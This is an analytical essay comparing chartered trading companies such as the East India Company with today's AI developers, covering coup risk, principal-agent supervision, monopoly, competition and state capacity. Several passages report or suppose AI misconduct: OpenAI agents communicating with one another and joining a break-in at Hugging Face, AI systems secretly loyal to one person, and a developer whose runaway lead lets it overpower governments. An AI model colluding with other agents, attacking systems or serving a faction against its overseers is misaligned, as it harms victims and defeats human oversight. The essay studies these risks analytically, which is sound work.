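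*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns of the opposite case, in which AI systems obey a few people too well. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, and soldiers and officials can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group might no longer need anyone else's consent. The paper includes the heads of AI companies among the people who might try to seize power this way. It focuses on systems that are loyal to one person, perhaps secretly, and on leaders with sole access to the strongest capabilities, such as hacking.

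The East India Company always depended on Indian cooperation. In 1845 it had 17 Indian soldiers for every European one, and it raised about nine-tenths of its war finance in India. If Davidson and his co-authors are right, an AI developer could one day have power that does not depend on such cooperation, so the company's history is not much help in judging how likely that is. The developer would first need machines that can fight and hold territory, and a lead so large that governments could not build the same machines to stop it. I would not call that impossible, but it is a forecast about future technology, and the break-in at Hugging Face does little to support it.

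The best reply to this line of argument is that having a dangerous capability is different from commanding a territory and being obeyed there. To draw revenue from Bengal, the company needed millions of people to hand over money every year against their will. Its first administration was tiny, about 250 clerks and 20,000 Indian soldiers by Open's count, but its staff were in Bengal, knew what each landlord owed, and would be back the next year. A cyberattack can do great damage without giving the attacker this kind of control.

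Control of infrastructure can still back up a threat, as criminals show when they lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom. A developer could presumably use its models to do the same. But ransom gangs survive by hiding, whereas an AI developer has a known address, employees who might refuse to help, and data centers that need electricity. Its home government could arrest its executives soon after the first ransom.

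This reply is weaker when a government uses the models. An army or police force that relies on a developer's systems already has territory and people who obey it, and better tools may let it coerce more of them with fewer staff. The state holds that coercive power, while the developer gains whatever influence comes from being hard to replace, which depends on the available substitutes.

AI developers can gain influence over people who depend on their systems, but unlike the chartered companies, they have no army or territory with which to make anyone stay.

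## Distance, delay and what the supervisor cannot see

The company men who made the secret deal with Mir Jafar in 1757 could not realistically have asked London for permission. A ship took four to six months to sail between Britain and India, and it might wait months more in port for the right winds. According to *A Double-Edged Sword* (Headrick, 2010), a history of communications in British India, a reply to a letter between the two countries took a year, and sometimes two.

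Distance delayed punishment too. Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, note that years could pass between a report of misconduct in Asia and any penalty for it. The directors also relied on the people they were trying to supervise for information, since employees wrote the reports and ships' officers carried them home.

### Principals and agents at two levels

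Economists call this the *principal-agent problem*, the difficulty a principal has in controlling an agent who acts for them when they cannot see all the agent does. The chartered companies had the problem at two levels, because the state had to supervise the company and the company had to supervise its men overseas. Phillips and Sharman point out that the chain could be longer, since regional headquarters such as Batavia and Madras had to supervise their own distant posts and ships. A minister in London who wanted to know what was happening in Bengal had to ask the directors, who knew mostly what their employees had chosen to write.

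*Principal Agent Relations and the Decline of the Royal African Company* (Norton, 2015) attributes the failure of the company, which traded in slaves on the West African coast, partly to contradictions between its roles as the state's agent and its own employees' principal.

A principal may also have to arm its agents. The sociologist Julia Adams argued in a 1996 article on the Dutch East India Company that a principal who gives agents military or political power risks creating a rival principal. Fassotte (2022), in *Information Management Across a Dispersed Geography*, uses letters between Amsterdam, Batavia and the Indian port of Surat from 1647 to 1650 to test how much control the Dutch directors had. The company spent a lot on gathering information, and much of it was useful for trade. But its agents passed on what suited them where they could, and Fassotte finds no clear sign that the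 letters kept them under control. This is a master's thesis about three years at one port, so it can't show whether the same was true across the whole company.

In *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* (1990), the economic historians Ann Carlos and Stephen Nicholas use the Hudson's Bay Company, the English fur-trading company in North America, to dispute the older view that slow communication made overseas managers uncontrollable. Its directors once told their men there that "wee must Leave it to your discretion for the management of our Trade", but the company also used bonuses and systematic accounts, searched its supply ships and intercepted private letters. Carlos and Nicholas (1993) fitted a model of the problem to the company's records and estimated that the company did control its managers. The company was probably easier to supervise than most, because it dealt mainly in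 one kind of goods and did not have to govern a territory like Bengal.

Which remedies worked also seems to have depended on how a company treated its men's private trade. *Agents with Principles*, a study of more than half a million seafarers employed by the Dutch company in the eighteenth century, finds that monitoring reduced desertion while the company kept private trade subordinate to its chain of command. When the company gave private trade priority, social bonds did more to prevent desertion. *(Un)principled Agents*, by Ruderman and van Waijenburg, concludes that competition aggravated the Royal African Company's trouble with its own men on the coast, where private traders crowded in after the company lost its monopoly in 1698.

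### What the English captains did in Asia

The most detailed evidence comes from the English East India Company's ships, for which Erikson and Bearman collected the routes of 4,572 voyages between 1601 and 1833. By 1680 the company had given up carrying goods between Asian ports and left that business to individuals. It still let officers use part of the hold for their own goods on those routes, so a captain could make money by staying in Asia and sailing from port to port. The company hired its ships and paid for the delays, which probably cost it as much as 36% of a season's profits.

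Captains did not record private trade in the company's books, so Erikson and Bearman infer it from the routes. They count a voyage as private trade if the ship stayed in Asia longer than the average for its season and also sailed a loop of three or more ports, returning to one it had already visited. By this measure, 288 of 1,070 voyages between 1680 and 1764, or about 27%, were private trade.

The measure could mistake a slow captain for a dishonest one, so the study checked it against the captains' careers. A private trader needed to know local customs and officials, and captains who knew them made more of the voyages counted as private trade. When the captain had already sailed in at least four of the regions on his route, 27 of 41 voyages counted as private trade, compared with 79 of 303 when he had sailed in none.

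Henry Kent, one of the captains Erikson and Bearman studied, left England for Bengal in November 1752 and stopped for about three months in Madagascar. He traded guns and alcohol for slaves, took more slaves from another company ship, and sailed on with 145, at a time when the company was not officially in the slave trade. He then missed the season for sailing home and kept the ship in Asia for another year. Erikson and Bearman could not find out what became of the people he had bought.

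The captains' disobedience was useful to the company. Erikson and Bearman mapped the network of ports that its ships connected, then removed the private voyages. Without them, English trade in Asia split into two separate parts in the networks for 1712, 1720 and 1728. To check that this was not just the effect of having fewer ships, they instead removed the same number of ordinary voyages to the same destinations, and the network stayed better connected. The directors had not planned this, and their letters are full of complaints about late ships.

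Hejeebu's *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* (2005) treats employees' private trade, along with the threat of dismissal, as part of what made the company's contracts work. Salaries and the bonds that employees posted before they left did little to enforce them. That makes sense if private trade was worth far more than the salary, because a man who lost his post would lose that trade too. So the company had some control over what its men did out of sight, but to keep it, the company had to let them get rich.

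The Dutch company was less willing to share and tried to control its agents by running everything through Batavia. According to Erikson and Bearman's summary of Adams's research, the officials there lived off the trade they already had and failed to pursue direct trade with China. Dutch employees used the English company's channels to send money home, which further weakened their own company's control over them.

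Although letters took as long as before, the company regained control over the English captains after about 1760, when more ships began sailing to fewer ports. Erikson and Bearman attribute this to the resources and new institutions that followed Plassey, and to growing competition, which made private trade less profitable. In the 1780s the company also reformed the sale of captaincies, which had let ship owners put their own men in command.

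### Steamships and the telegraph

Headrick's figures for a message between Britain and India fall by a factor of more than a thousand within a lifetime:

| Date | Means | Time one way |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1830s | Sailing ship around Africa | 4–6 months |
| 1830 | Steamer from Bombay to Suez, then on to London | 59 days |
| By 1858 | Regular steamers through Egypt | 4–6 weeks |
| 1865 | Telegraph through the Ottoman Empire | About 6 days |
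| 1870 | Undersea cable | 6 hours |
| By 1900 | Undersea cable | 1–2 hours |

The cable came too late to affect the company's government of India, which the British state had taken over twelve years earlier. News of the 1857 uprising took forty days to reach London. The telegraph did help the British inside India, where lines already connected the main cities. A message from Calcutta to Bombay that had once taken a month now took less than a day, and one British official said the telegraph had "saved India".

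The cable probably then tightened London's control over its officials in India, but Headrick offers less evidence for this than one might expect. His clearest case of politicians interfering from a distance is the Crimean War of the 1850s, when telegraph lines let the British and French governments meddle in operations at the front. In India, he is more interested in how the network weakened British rule. Middle-class Indians could afford telegrams, and newspapers used them to spread the boycott of British goods that began in Bengal after 1904.

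Faster messages also did not make committees work faster. Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general who brought the telegraph to India, complained in 1852 that public business moved at a discouraging pace, and blamed both the distance from England and "the number of functionaries, boards, references, correspondences, and several Governments in India". Parliament tightened its supervision of the company several times between 1773 and 1833, when most letters still travelled by sailing ship.

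### Nearby developers, opaque models

Governments face no such delay with AI developers. The federal court that heard Anthropic's case against the Pentagon in 2026 sits in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its head office. Data centers are large and use enormous amounts of electricity, so a developer would find it hard to hide one. Some are abroad, but the executives who decide what runs in them are mostly at home, where a judge can summon them.

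Some people would reply that opacity has replaced distance. An official can stand next to the computers that hold a model and still not know what the model can do. American government lawyers argued something similar on July 30, 2026, in a hearing about the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. They told Judge Rita Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Defense Department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

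The lawyers had a reason to stress this, because the harder a model is to check, the easier it is to justify penalizing its maker on suspicion. Lin ruled against the government and found that it had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. But the lawyers' technical point is mostly right. A model is a vast set of numbers fixed during training, and an inspector can't tell from reading them how it will behave.

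Governments cannot see some things because developers keep them secret. A developer can use a new model inside the company for months before outsiders learn what it can do. Lawmakers could require disclosure or send inspectors, but inspections would work only if the inspectors understood what they found and wanted to find it. The Dutch company's inspectors could open every chest on ships returning from Asia, but *A Colonial Tragedy*, a book on the company, says they were usually willing to look the other way for a small tip.

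Secrecy is only part of the problem, because the developer may not know what its model will do either. An inspector who questioned OpenAI's staff the day before its agents broke into Hugging Face would probably have learned little about what was coming. In Bengal, by contrast, the company's men knew what they had agreed with Mir Jafar, but the directors were too far away to hear of it.

A government is in one way much better placed than the directors were, because if it has access to a model, it can run it thousands of times on the same task and see what happens. Nobody could do that with Robert Clive, who commanded the company's troops at Plassey. Tests can still miss behavior that appears only when the model has real tools and real targets, but they are much better than waiting for reports by letter, as the directors had to.

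### A supervision ratio

A simple ratio makes it easier to compare these delays. Add up the time a supervisor needs to learn of something, decide what to do and enforce the decision, then divide by the time the other party needs to act:

supervision ratio = (time to learn + time to decide + time to enforce) ÷ time to act

At values above 1, the act is complete before the supervisor can stop it. The figures below are illustrations based on round numbers, and different assumptions would give different results.

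| Case | Learn | Decide | Enforce | Act | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal, 1757 | 5 months | 1 month | 5 months | 2 months | 5.5 |
| Bengal, if the 1870 cable had existed | 6 hours | 1 month | 6 hours | 2 months | About 0.5 |
| Government order to an AI developer | 7 days | 7 days | 1 day | 90 days | About 0.17 |
| Law that must respond to each new model | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 8 |

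For Bengal, the time to act is roughly how long the company's men took to defeat the nawab after deciding to replace him. For the developer, it is the time needed to prepare and release a new model, which I have put at three months. With sailing times of four to six months, the ratio for Bengal ranges from 4.5 to 6.5, so London could not have stopped Plassey on any reasonable assumption.

The result for the government order is much more fragile. It assumes officials hear about a model a week after work on the release begins. If they hear about it only on release day, the ratio rises from 0.17 to about 1.1. The ratio also depends on which action the developer takes. When Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's access on less than five days' notice, a government that needed fifteen days to respond would have had a ratio of at least 3.

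Courts can also stop an order altogether. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's label and President Trump's instruction that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products. The dispute began in February 2026, and the two sides were still in court at the end of July. Wind delayed the orders of the directors in London, whereas the Pentagon's delay came from judicial review, and few people would want to remove it.

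The law does worse than the sailing ships, but legislatures were slow in the eighteenth century too. Parliament reorganized the government of Bengal in 1773, eight years after the company won the right to collect taxes there, and slow mail can explain only a small part of that delay. The ratio of 8 applies only to a law that has to catch up with each model in turn. Legislators can write rules that cover models nobody has built yet, or give officials the power to issue orders, in which case the ratio for an order applies. They would still need to find out about the models in time.

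### AI agents as distant servants

AI agents may be the closest thing today to the company's men in Asia. A developer or customer gives an agent a task and broad discretion, and stops watching. This adds another layer of supervision, since the state supervises the developer and the developer supervises the agents. Erikson and Bearman suspected that officers who spent months together at sea found it easier to collude, and OpenAI's agents were also communicating with one another before the attack on Hugging Face.

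With AI agents, the delay has a different cause. A developer can learn immediately what its agent does, but the agent may finish in a minute what a person needs an hour to check. Outsiders are slower still. California sued OpenAI about four months after the break-in.

Unlike the directors, the developer can record every step its agents take and, if it notices a problem, shut them all down at once. Within weeks METR could describe what OpenAI's agents had done, while nobody has worked out what Henry Kent did with 145 people. Such records help only if a person or another system reads them in time.

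The threat of dismissal that Hejeebu describes worked on the company's men but would not work on agents, which have no fortune to bring home and no post to lose. A developer has to change how an agent behaves through training or restrict what it can reach. Agents are also less independent of one another than captains were. Each captain decided for himself whether to trade on the side, and about a quarter of the voyages show signs of it. Copies of the same model probably share the same faults, which may be one reason why so many of OpenAI's agents joined the attack.

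Distance gave the chartered companies' servants independence. AI developers have a similar independence because a government, though it can reach them within a day, may not learn in time what their models can do.

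## Monopoly by law and competition between AI developers

The English company's charter gave it the sole English right to trade with Asia, so it treated interlopers, the English merchants who sent their own ships there, much more harshly than its own captains who traded on the side.

### Why rulers granted sole rights

Protecting trade in Asia was expensive, and it was hard to make everyone who benefited pay for it. Once the company had built a fort and agreed customs duties with a local ruler, an interloper could profit from both and undercut the company's prices. According to *Parting Companies*, Pettigrew and Van Cleve's history of two English trading monopolies, the company used this argument in suits for damages, claiming that separate traders ought to help pay for its establishment in India.

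Investors also had to tie up their money for years. Marcuzzi and Terzi think a modern economist would recognize the case for monopoly, since a trade with high fixed costs and risks needed a large pool of capital and some assurance of a return. Critics at the time objected that the monopolies fixed prices and shut out other merchants.

The slave trade is some evidence for the critics. It grew greatly after Parliament largely ended the Royal African Company's monopoly, so merchants evidently did not need a monopoly to take part. Parliament treated the East India Company more favorably. Pettigrew and Van Cleve attribute this partly to domestic politics and partly to the company's usefulness, because it had the beginnings of a territorial government in Asia and provided military supplies in England.

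### How the company dealt with interlopers

When the company seized an interloper's ship and cargo, half the proceeds went to the Crown. The company later developed a cheaper method. When it learned that a ship in London was loading for Asia, it asked the admiralty court to hold the ship in port until the owner posted a bond, which he would lose if the voyage broke the monopoly.

The company also wanted a court to confirm its charter, but one senior judge had called the seizure power the "weakest clause in the patent". So when the company sued an interloper named Thomas Sandys, it asked only for damages. The King's Bench heard *East India Company v. Sandys* between 1683 and 1685. The defence argued that the king could keep particular subjects at home during a war or a plague, but could not close a trade to nearly everyone forever.

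The judges sided with the company, rejecting the idea that an Englishman's right to trade outranked the king's control of foreign affairs. In *The Argument of the Lord Chief Justice*, Jeffreys held that the exclusive patent was valid. But he remarked that it would be hard to defend all the charter's powers of forfeiture and imprisonment, and that the company's lawyers had avoided the subject. The company went on to sue many other traders, and forty-five people asked the king to pardon them for breaking its charter.

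After the revolution of 1688, John Holt, who had argued for the company in the Sandys case, became chief justice and ruled against it. He would not accept a seizure just because one of the company's own courts had approved it. The company settled that case, probably because it did not want to put its charter on trial. Pettigrew and Van Cleve show that the companies kept using bonds and suits for damages, though some historians have concluded that Holt's court destroyed the trading monopolies. The East India Company was still authorizing seizures in the mid-1690s, with the king's support.

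Even so, many interlopers got through, with help from foreign companies and from Asian officials who wanted a share of the profits. The most serious English competitor was a company that the government chartered in 1698. The two companies fought for about a decade, until the lord treasurer, Sidney Godolphin, set the terms of their union. The United Company took over in 1709.

### A monopoly that stopped at the border

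The English charter could not bind a Dutch or French merchant. Each government gave one company the sole right to trade, and the companies then competed with one another, sometimes by force. Marcuzzi and Terzi calculated each company's share of the tonnage that sailed around the Cape of Good Hope. The Portuguese fleet's share peaked in the 1570s, the Dutch company's in the 1710s, the French company's in the 1750s and the English company's in the 1820s. Smaller companies from Denmark, Sweden and Ostend also took part.

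The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and under the 2023 American merger guidelines any market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The English company's legal monopoly scores 10,000 if only English trade is counted. On the whole Cape route, the Dutch company's share of about 72% in the 1710s contributes 72², or 5,184. The other 28% could add at most 784, if a single competitor carried all of it.

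| Market | Leader's share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| English trade with Asia, in law | 100% | 10,000 |
| Cape route, 1710s | 72% | 5,184–5,968 |
| Mass launched to orbit, worldwide, 2025 | About 80% | 6,400–6,800 |
| Mass launched to orbit, United States, 2025 | 94% | 8,836–8,872 |
| Four AI developers with equal shares | 25% | 2,500 |
| Four AI developers with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% | 40% | 3,000 |

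The last two rows use invented shares, because people reach AI models through so many products that use is much harder to count than tonnes. But a market with only four developers always scores at least 2,500 however they divide it, which makes it highly concentrated. Even with quite uneven shares, it is far less concentrated than the Cape route was or rocket launches are.

### How close the AI developers are

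The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap in points can be converted into a rough number of months. The table makes this conversion using scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026.

| Developer | Model | Score | Months behind the leader |
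|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 | 8 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 8 |

Including xAI, there are five to eight frontier developers, depending on whether one counts the Chinese companies. The order within the top four means little, because the margin of error for GPT-5.5 Pro alone runs from 156 to 167.

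The lead has since passed between Anthropic and OpenAI several times. In June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161, one point more than GPT-5.5 Pro, which ProPakistani reported as Anthropic's first lead in over a year. OpenAI regained the lead with GPT-6 Astra. On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 against Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At 14 points a year, that five-point lead is a little over four months of progress. Eight days later OpenAI had a model of about the same strength, GPT-6.2 Astra, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places the two together at the top of the index.

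Which model is best also depends on the work. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record in mathematics while Fable 5.1 was still better at software. On the coding tests in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta scored nearly the same, and Astra matched the quality of Fable 5's work for less than half the price. In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new set of 206 professional tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), but thought it poor at software engineering. A customer who is unhappy with one of these companies can usually get similar work from another.

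### Models that nobody can switch off

Customers can also switch to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run them. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, between January and May 2026. To measure the lag on each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

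This test was lenient, because an open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in only 5% of the trials in which the researchers reshuffled the test data. When they required it to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. An 8-point gap at 14 points a year comes to almost seven months. Six or seven months is probably the better estimate, and the true lag may be longer because open-weight models do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

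Open-weight models lag the frontier by a similar amount in hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in October 2026, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI institute estimates it at four to seven months. In Epoch AI's tests, Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. An open-weight model half a year behind the frontier can still do a great deal, including harm, and its developer cannot recall it.

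### Where the concentration is

There is less competition among the companies that supply AI developers than among the developers themselves. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and a few cloud companies rent them out. Bogaart and her co-authors report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, and about 10% to China.

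Google is the main exception to the dependence on Nvidia, because it designs its own chips with Broadcom. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Broadcom's shipments of these chips at roughly 800,000 in one quarter of 2026. But Google also sells cloud services, trains the Gemini models and has invested in Anthropic, so Google and Anthropic are less independent of each other than they look in the table.

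Money is a barrier too. Few newcomers could borrow $32 billion within a day, as Google's parent did. Gautam Mukunda, a business columnist, argues in The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* that no company has a monopoly on AI yet, but that investors' valuations make sense only if one of them gains one. The second claim goes too far, since three or four companies could all be very profitable in a large enough market. More plausibly, he suggests that the companies may compete harder for political power if none of them wins.

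SpaceX got close to a monopoly on launches partly by being its own largest customer. Marcuzzi and Terzi report that 72% of its launches in 2025 carried Starlink satellites. With each launch, the company also learns something and lowers its costs. NASA tried to keep other launch companies in the market, with little success.

SpaceX owns xAI, but its control of rockets has not put xAI at the top of Epoch AI's index. That could change if Musk's plan for data centers in orbit works, since competitors might then have to buy launches from SpaceX.

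### Three months' lead at ten times the pace

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, describes in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) how one AI developer could get far ahead of the others. The leading companies are only months apart, and their products are fairly interchangeable. But if AI systems take over much of AI research and speed it up enormously, a lead of the same number of months would amount to far more progress. The company in front at that point might soon have AI vastly better than anyone else's.

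Others might then be unable to defend themselves against the company's AI systems without using those same systems. In Cotra's example, we would have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". If the company sold its AI to the army and the police, both would depend on AI that might be loyal to the company. If it kept the AI to itself, it might develop weapons that threatened the American military.

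Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its research speeds up tenfold. The other company, still working at the old pace, needs three months to reach the same point, and by then the leader has made thirty months' worth of progress. On Epoch AI's index that is 35 points, about the distance between the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026.

This assumes that the follower gets no speed-up at all until it reaches exactly the point where the leader's began. That is unlikely, because a company three months behind would have AI researchers almost as good. The general formula is:

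gap = starting lead × (leader's pace ÷ follower's pace)

| Starting lead | Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Gap when the follower reaches the same point | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 | 1 | 30 months | 35 |
| 3 months | 10 | 5 | 6 months | 7 |
| 3 months | 10 | 8 | 3.75 months | 4 |
| 1 month | 10 | 1 | 10 months | 12 |

The result depends at least as much on how abruptly the speed-up arrives as on its size. If the speed-up is gradual, a company three months behind stays fairly close. The gap would keep growing after that only if the pace of progress kept rising as the AI improved.

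The leader would also need enough computing power. According to Bogaart and her co-authors, the amount of computing capacity the world adds each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If AI research depends heavily on running experiments, ten times as much thinking would not produce ten times as much progress. Competitors would also have to fail to copy the leader's methods, and governments would have to not intervene. Linch, one of Cotra's readers, thinks it much more likely that the state would nationalize the companies in part or in full.

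The evidence that such a speed-up has begun is weak. Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, but Bogaart and her co-authors point out that it is only one data point. In a post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up only once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI did so in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic in late 2025. He suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came from the same training method, a year later, and not from AI doing the research. If so, OpenAI's head start brought it a period of dominance, but Anthropic caught up.

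AI models also do much worse at ordinary work than on tests. Hong gave six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, real tasks from the institute's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts extrapolated from test scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how long a task their AI can complete with 80% reliability. The forecast task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These results are good reasons to doubt that a sudden speed-up is close, but they don't rule one out later.

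Cotra considers keeping several companies evenly matched, but she thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave each of them less time to make its systems safe. She prefers requiring developers to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with outsiders checking both. The sales rule would do most to prevent a gap like the one in the table's top row, because competitors could use the leader's AI for their own research.

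### Could a safety license become a monopoly?

Cotra's worry about racing could also support the opposite policy of having the government license only one developer, or very few, so that they have time to be careful. The argument would resemble the old case for giving chartered companies a monopoly, except that the justification would be safety instead of the cost of forts.

A license that anyone can get by meeting the conditions does not create a monopoly. Licensing could create one if the government limited the number of licenses, or if the tests and security rules cost so much that only the existing leaders could afford them. The second danger is greater because nobody has to intend it. The proposal for voluntary certification by private bodies mostly avoids the problem, since an uncertified developer could still operate. A government that chose a single developer would probably have to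 control its prices, as governments do with utilities.

A regulator could enforce the license at home much as the company did in London. A large data center is at least as visible as a ship being loaded, and an official could hold up the work until the developer met the conditions. Abroad, the regulator would have no power over the Chinese companies in the table, some of which publish their models for anyone to download. The license holder would have an advantage of perhaps six or seven months over a free substitute, unless the government also stopped its own citizens from using foreign models. Officials could seize a copy of a model, as the East India Company could confiscate an interloper's cargo, but all the other copies would remain in use.

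The chartered companies' monopoly is a misleading guide to AI developers, which have no exclusive rights and compete with rivals within months of them. However, a very abrupt speed-up in AI research or a badly designed license could give one developer a similar position.

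## What governments could do to companies then and now

A government that wants to license AI developers needs money and officials who understand the business. Elizabeth I had little money and few such officials when she chartered the East India Company. O'Brien (2005), in *Fiscal and Financial Preconditions for the Rise of British Naval Hegemony 1485-1815*, estimates that Tudor and Stuart governments took only 2–3% of national income in peacetime and 5–6% in war. Spain was richer, but Phillips and Sharman note that its crown still conquered its American empire almost entirely through adventurers who armed and financed themselves.

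| Government | Revenue as a share of national income |
|---|---|
| England around 1600, in peacetime | 2–3% |
| England just before 1688 | 3–4% |
| England around 1700, in peacetime | 8–10% |
| Britain around 1810, at war | About 16–21% |
| United States, federal government, 2025 | About 17% |
| United Kingdom, all government, since the late 1940s | 31–43% |

The 1810 figure is a rough calculation that starts from the 3–4% given in O'Brien (2008), *The History, Nature and Economic Significance of an Exceptional Fiscal State*. Tax revenue rose sixteenfold in real terms between 1670 and 1810 while output tripled, so the share rose about fivefold. The modern British range is from the House of Commons Library. The American figure covers only federal taxes, yet it is about the same in peacetime as Britain's was during the war against Napoleon.

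Much of the British money went into the navy, which overtook the Dutch fleet in the late seventeenth century and the French in the early eighteenth. A 74-gun ship cost £50,000 in 1780, ten times as much as the largest factory in England. *Dissecting the Sinews of Power* (Dal Bó, Hutková and colleagues, 2022) shows that by about 1800 more than half of Britain's indirect taxes fell on traded goods. Tea, which the East India Company imported, was one of the most lucrative, so taxes on the company's trade helped the state outgrow it.

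### How the Crown learned to collect its own taxes

For most of the seventeenth century, the English Crown also relied on private companies at home. It leased the right to collect customs duties to syndicates of merchants known as tax farmers. They paid a fixed sum each year, kept whatever they collected above it, and lent the king money.

In 1670 the customs farmers asked Charles II to agree in advance how much less they would owe if another Dutch war disrupted trade. His ministers thought merchants should not raise questions about foreign policy. They cancelled the contract, repaid the loans and set up a royal customs service. In 1683 the Crown also took over collecting the excise, a tax on goods such as beer, and its commissioners kept the farmers' managers and staff. O'Brien argues that the Treasury could do this because it had learned the work during decades of supervising the farmers.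 By the 1780s the government employed about 8,000 people to collect taxes, roughly three times as many as in 1690.

This history shows that stopping a company, understanding it, and doing its work are separate abilities. The king could always have cancelled a lease, but he could cancel this one without serious harm because his officials understood the accounts and could collect the duties themselves.

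The British government was much further behind in its knowledge of India. No government department had India as its main business until 1784, when Parliament set up a board of six privy councillors, most of them politicians with other jobs. Before that, nearly everyone in London who understood Indian affairs was a director of the East India Company or had returned from its service. Parliament could have ended the company's privileges by passing a law, but it had nobody to send to Bengal who could assess the taxes.

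Phillips and Sharman argue that the companies rose because European states had this kind of weakness, and declined as the states gradually overcame it. In the nineteenth century, for example, governments began to choose salaried colonial officials by competitive examination, which gave them administrators they could trust at a distance.

The explanation is convincing about why states could replace the companies, but less so about when they did. By 1810 Britain was raising perhaps a fifth of national income in taxes and had the strongest navy in the world, yet it let the East India Company govern India until 1858.

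### A day's revenue

The English company was large relative to its own government. In 1800 its revenue was about £8 million, around a quarter of the British government's roughly £30 million.

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. The US federal government collected about $5.2 trillion that year, or $14 billion a day, so it collected slightly more in a day than OpenAI did in a year. Developers' revenues have grown quickly since then, but even $100 billion a year would equal only about a week of federal revenue. Developers can spend much more than their revenue, because they also get money from investors and lenders. The $32 billion that Alphabet borrowed within 24 hours equals a little over two days of federal revenue.

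### Stopping a developer

A seventeenth-century king could hold a company's ships in London or refuse to renew its charter, but he had no quick way to stop what it was doing in Asia. A modern government has many more options, though the fast ones tend to be narrow.

| Instrument | What it can stop | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | Sales to the government | Days or weeks |
| Export control | Sales of chips or models to particular countries | At once, if officials already have the legal power |
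| Criminal law | People who have broken the law | Hours for an arrest, often a year or more for a conviction |
| Licensing | Training or releasing a model without permission | At once, but only after legislators have passed a law |
| Antitrust | Mergers and abuses of a monopoly | Months for a merger, years for a monopoly |
| Taxation | Nothing directly, but it can make an activity unprofitable | Months to pass a law, then every year |

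Governments can act quickly through export controls. In August 2022 the Commerce Department wrote to Nvidia requiring a license, effective immediately, for sales of its best AI chips to China. Antitrust cases can take much longer. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the judge ordered remedies in September 2025, without making Google sell its Chrome browser. A five-year case is of little use against a developer that releases several models a year.

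American governments also have to defend these measures in court, as the Pentagon found in its dispute with Anthropic. China's government has less to fear from legal challenges. Clifford mentions two examples from its crackdown on internet companies. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market launch of the payments company Ant two days before trading was due to start. The following summer, they had the ride-hailing app Didi removed from app stores within days of its New York listing.

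These cases are good evidence that a state can stop a very large technology company if it wants to. But Chinese passengers could use other ride-hailing apps, so stopping Didi's growth caused the government few problems. It would be much harder to do the same to a company whose models the army and the tax office use every day.

### Understanding the models

The American body that tests AI models is a center in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about what the federal government collects in a minute. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements to buy from four AI developers were worth up to $200 million each. In total, that is up to 80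 times what the government spends each year on the center that tests their models.

Estimates of the center's budget vary a little, but nobody seems to think it is enough. A June presentation by the center's parent agency, NIST (2026), puts it at $11 million, with a plan to raise it to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year. The think tank IFP puts it at $15 million and estimates that the center needs at least $84 million. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. OpenAI has also asked for more money for the center. Even $100 million is only about ten minutes of federal revenue, so Congress could easily pay for more testing, whereas Elizabeth I could not have paid for a navy in the Indian Ocean.

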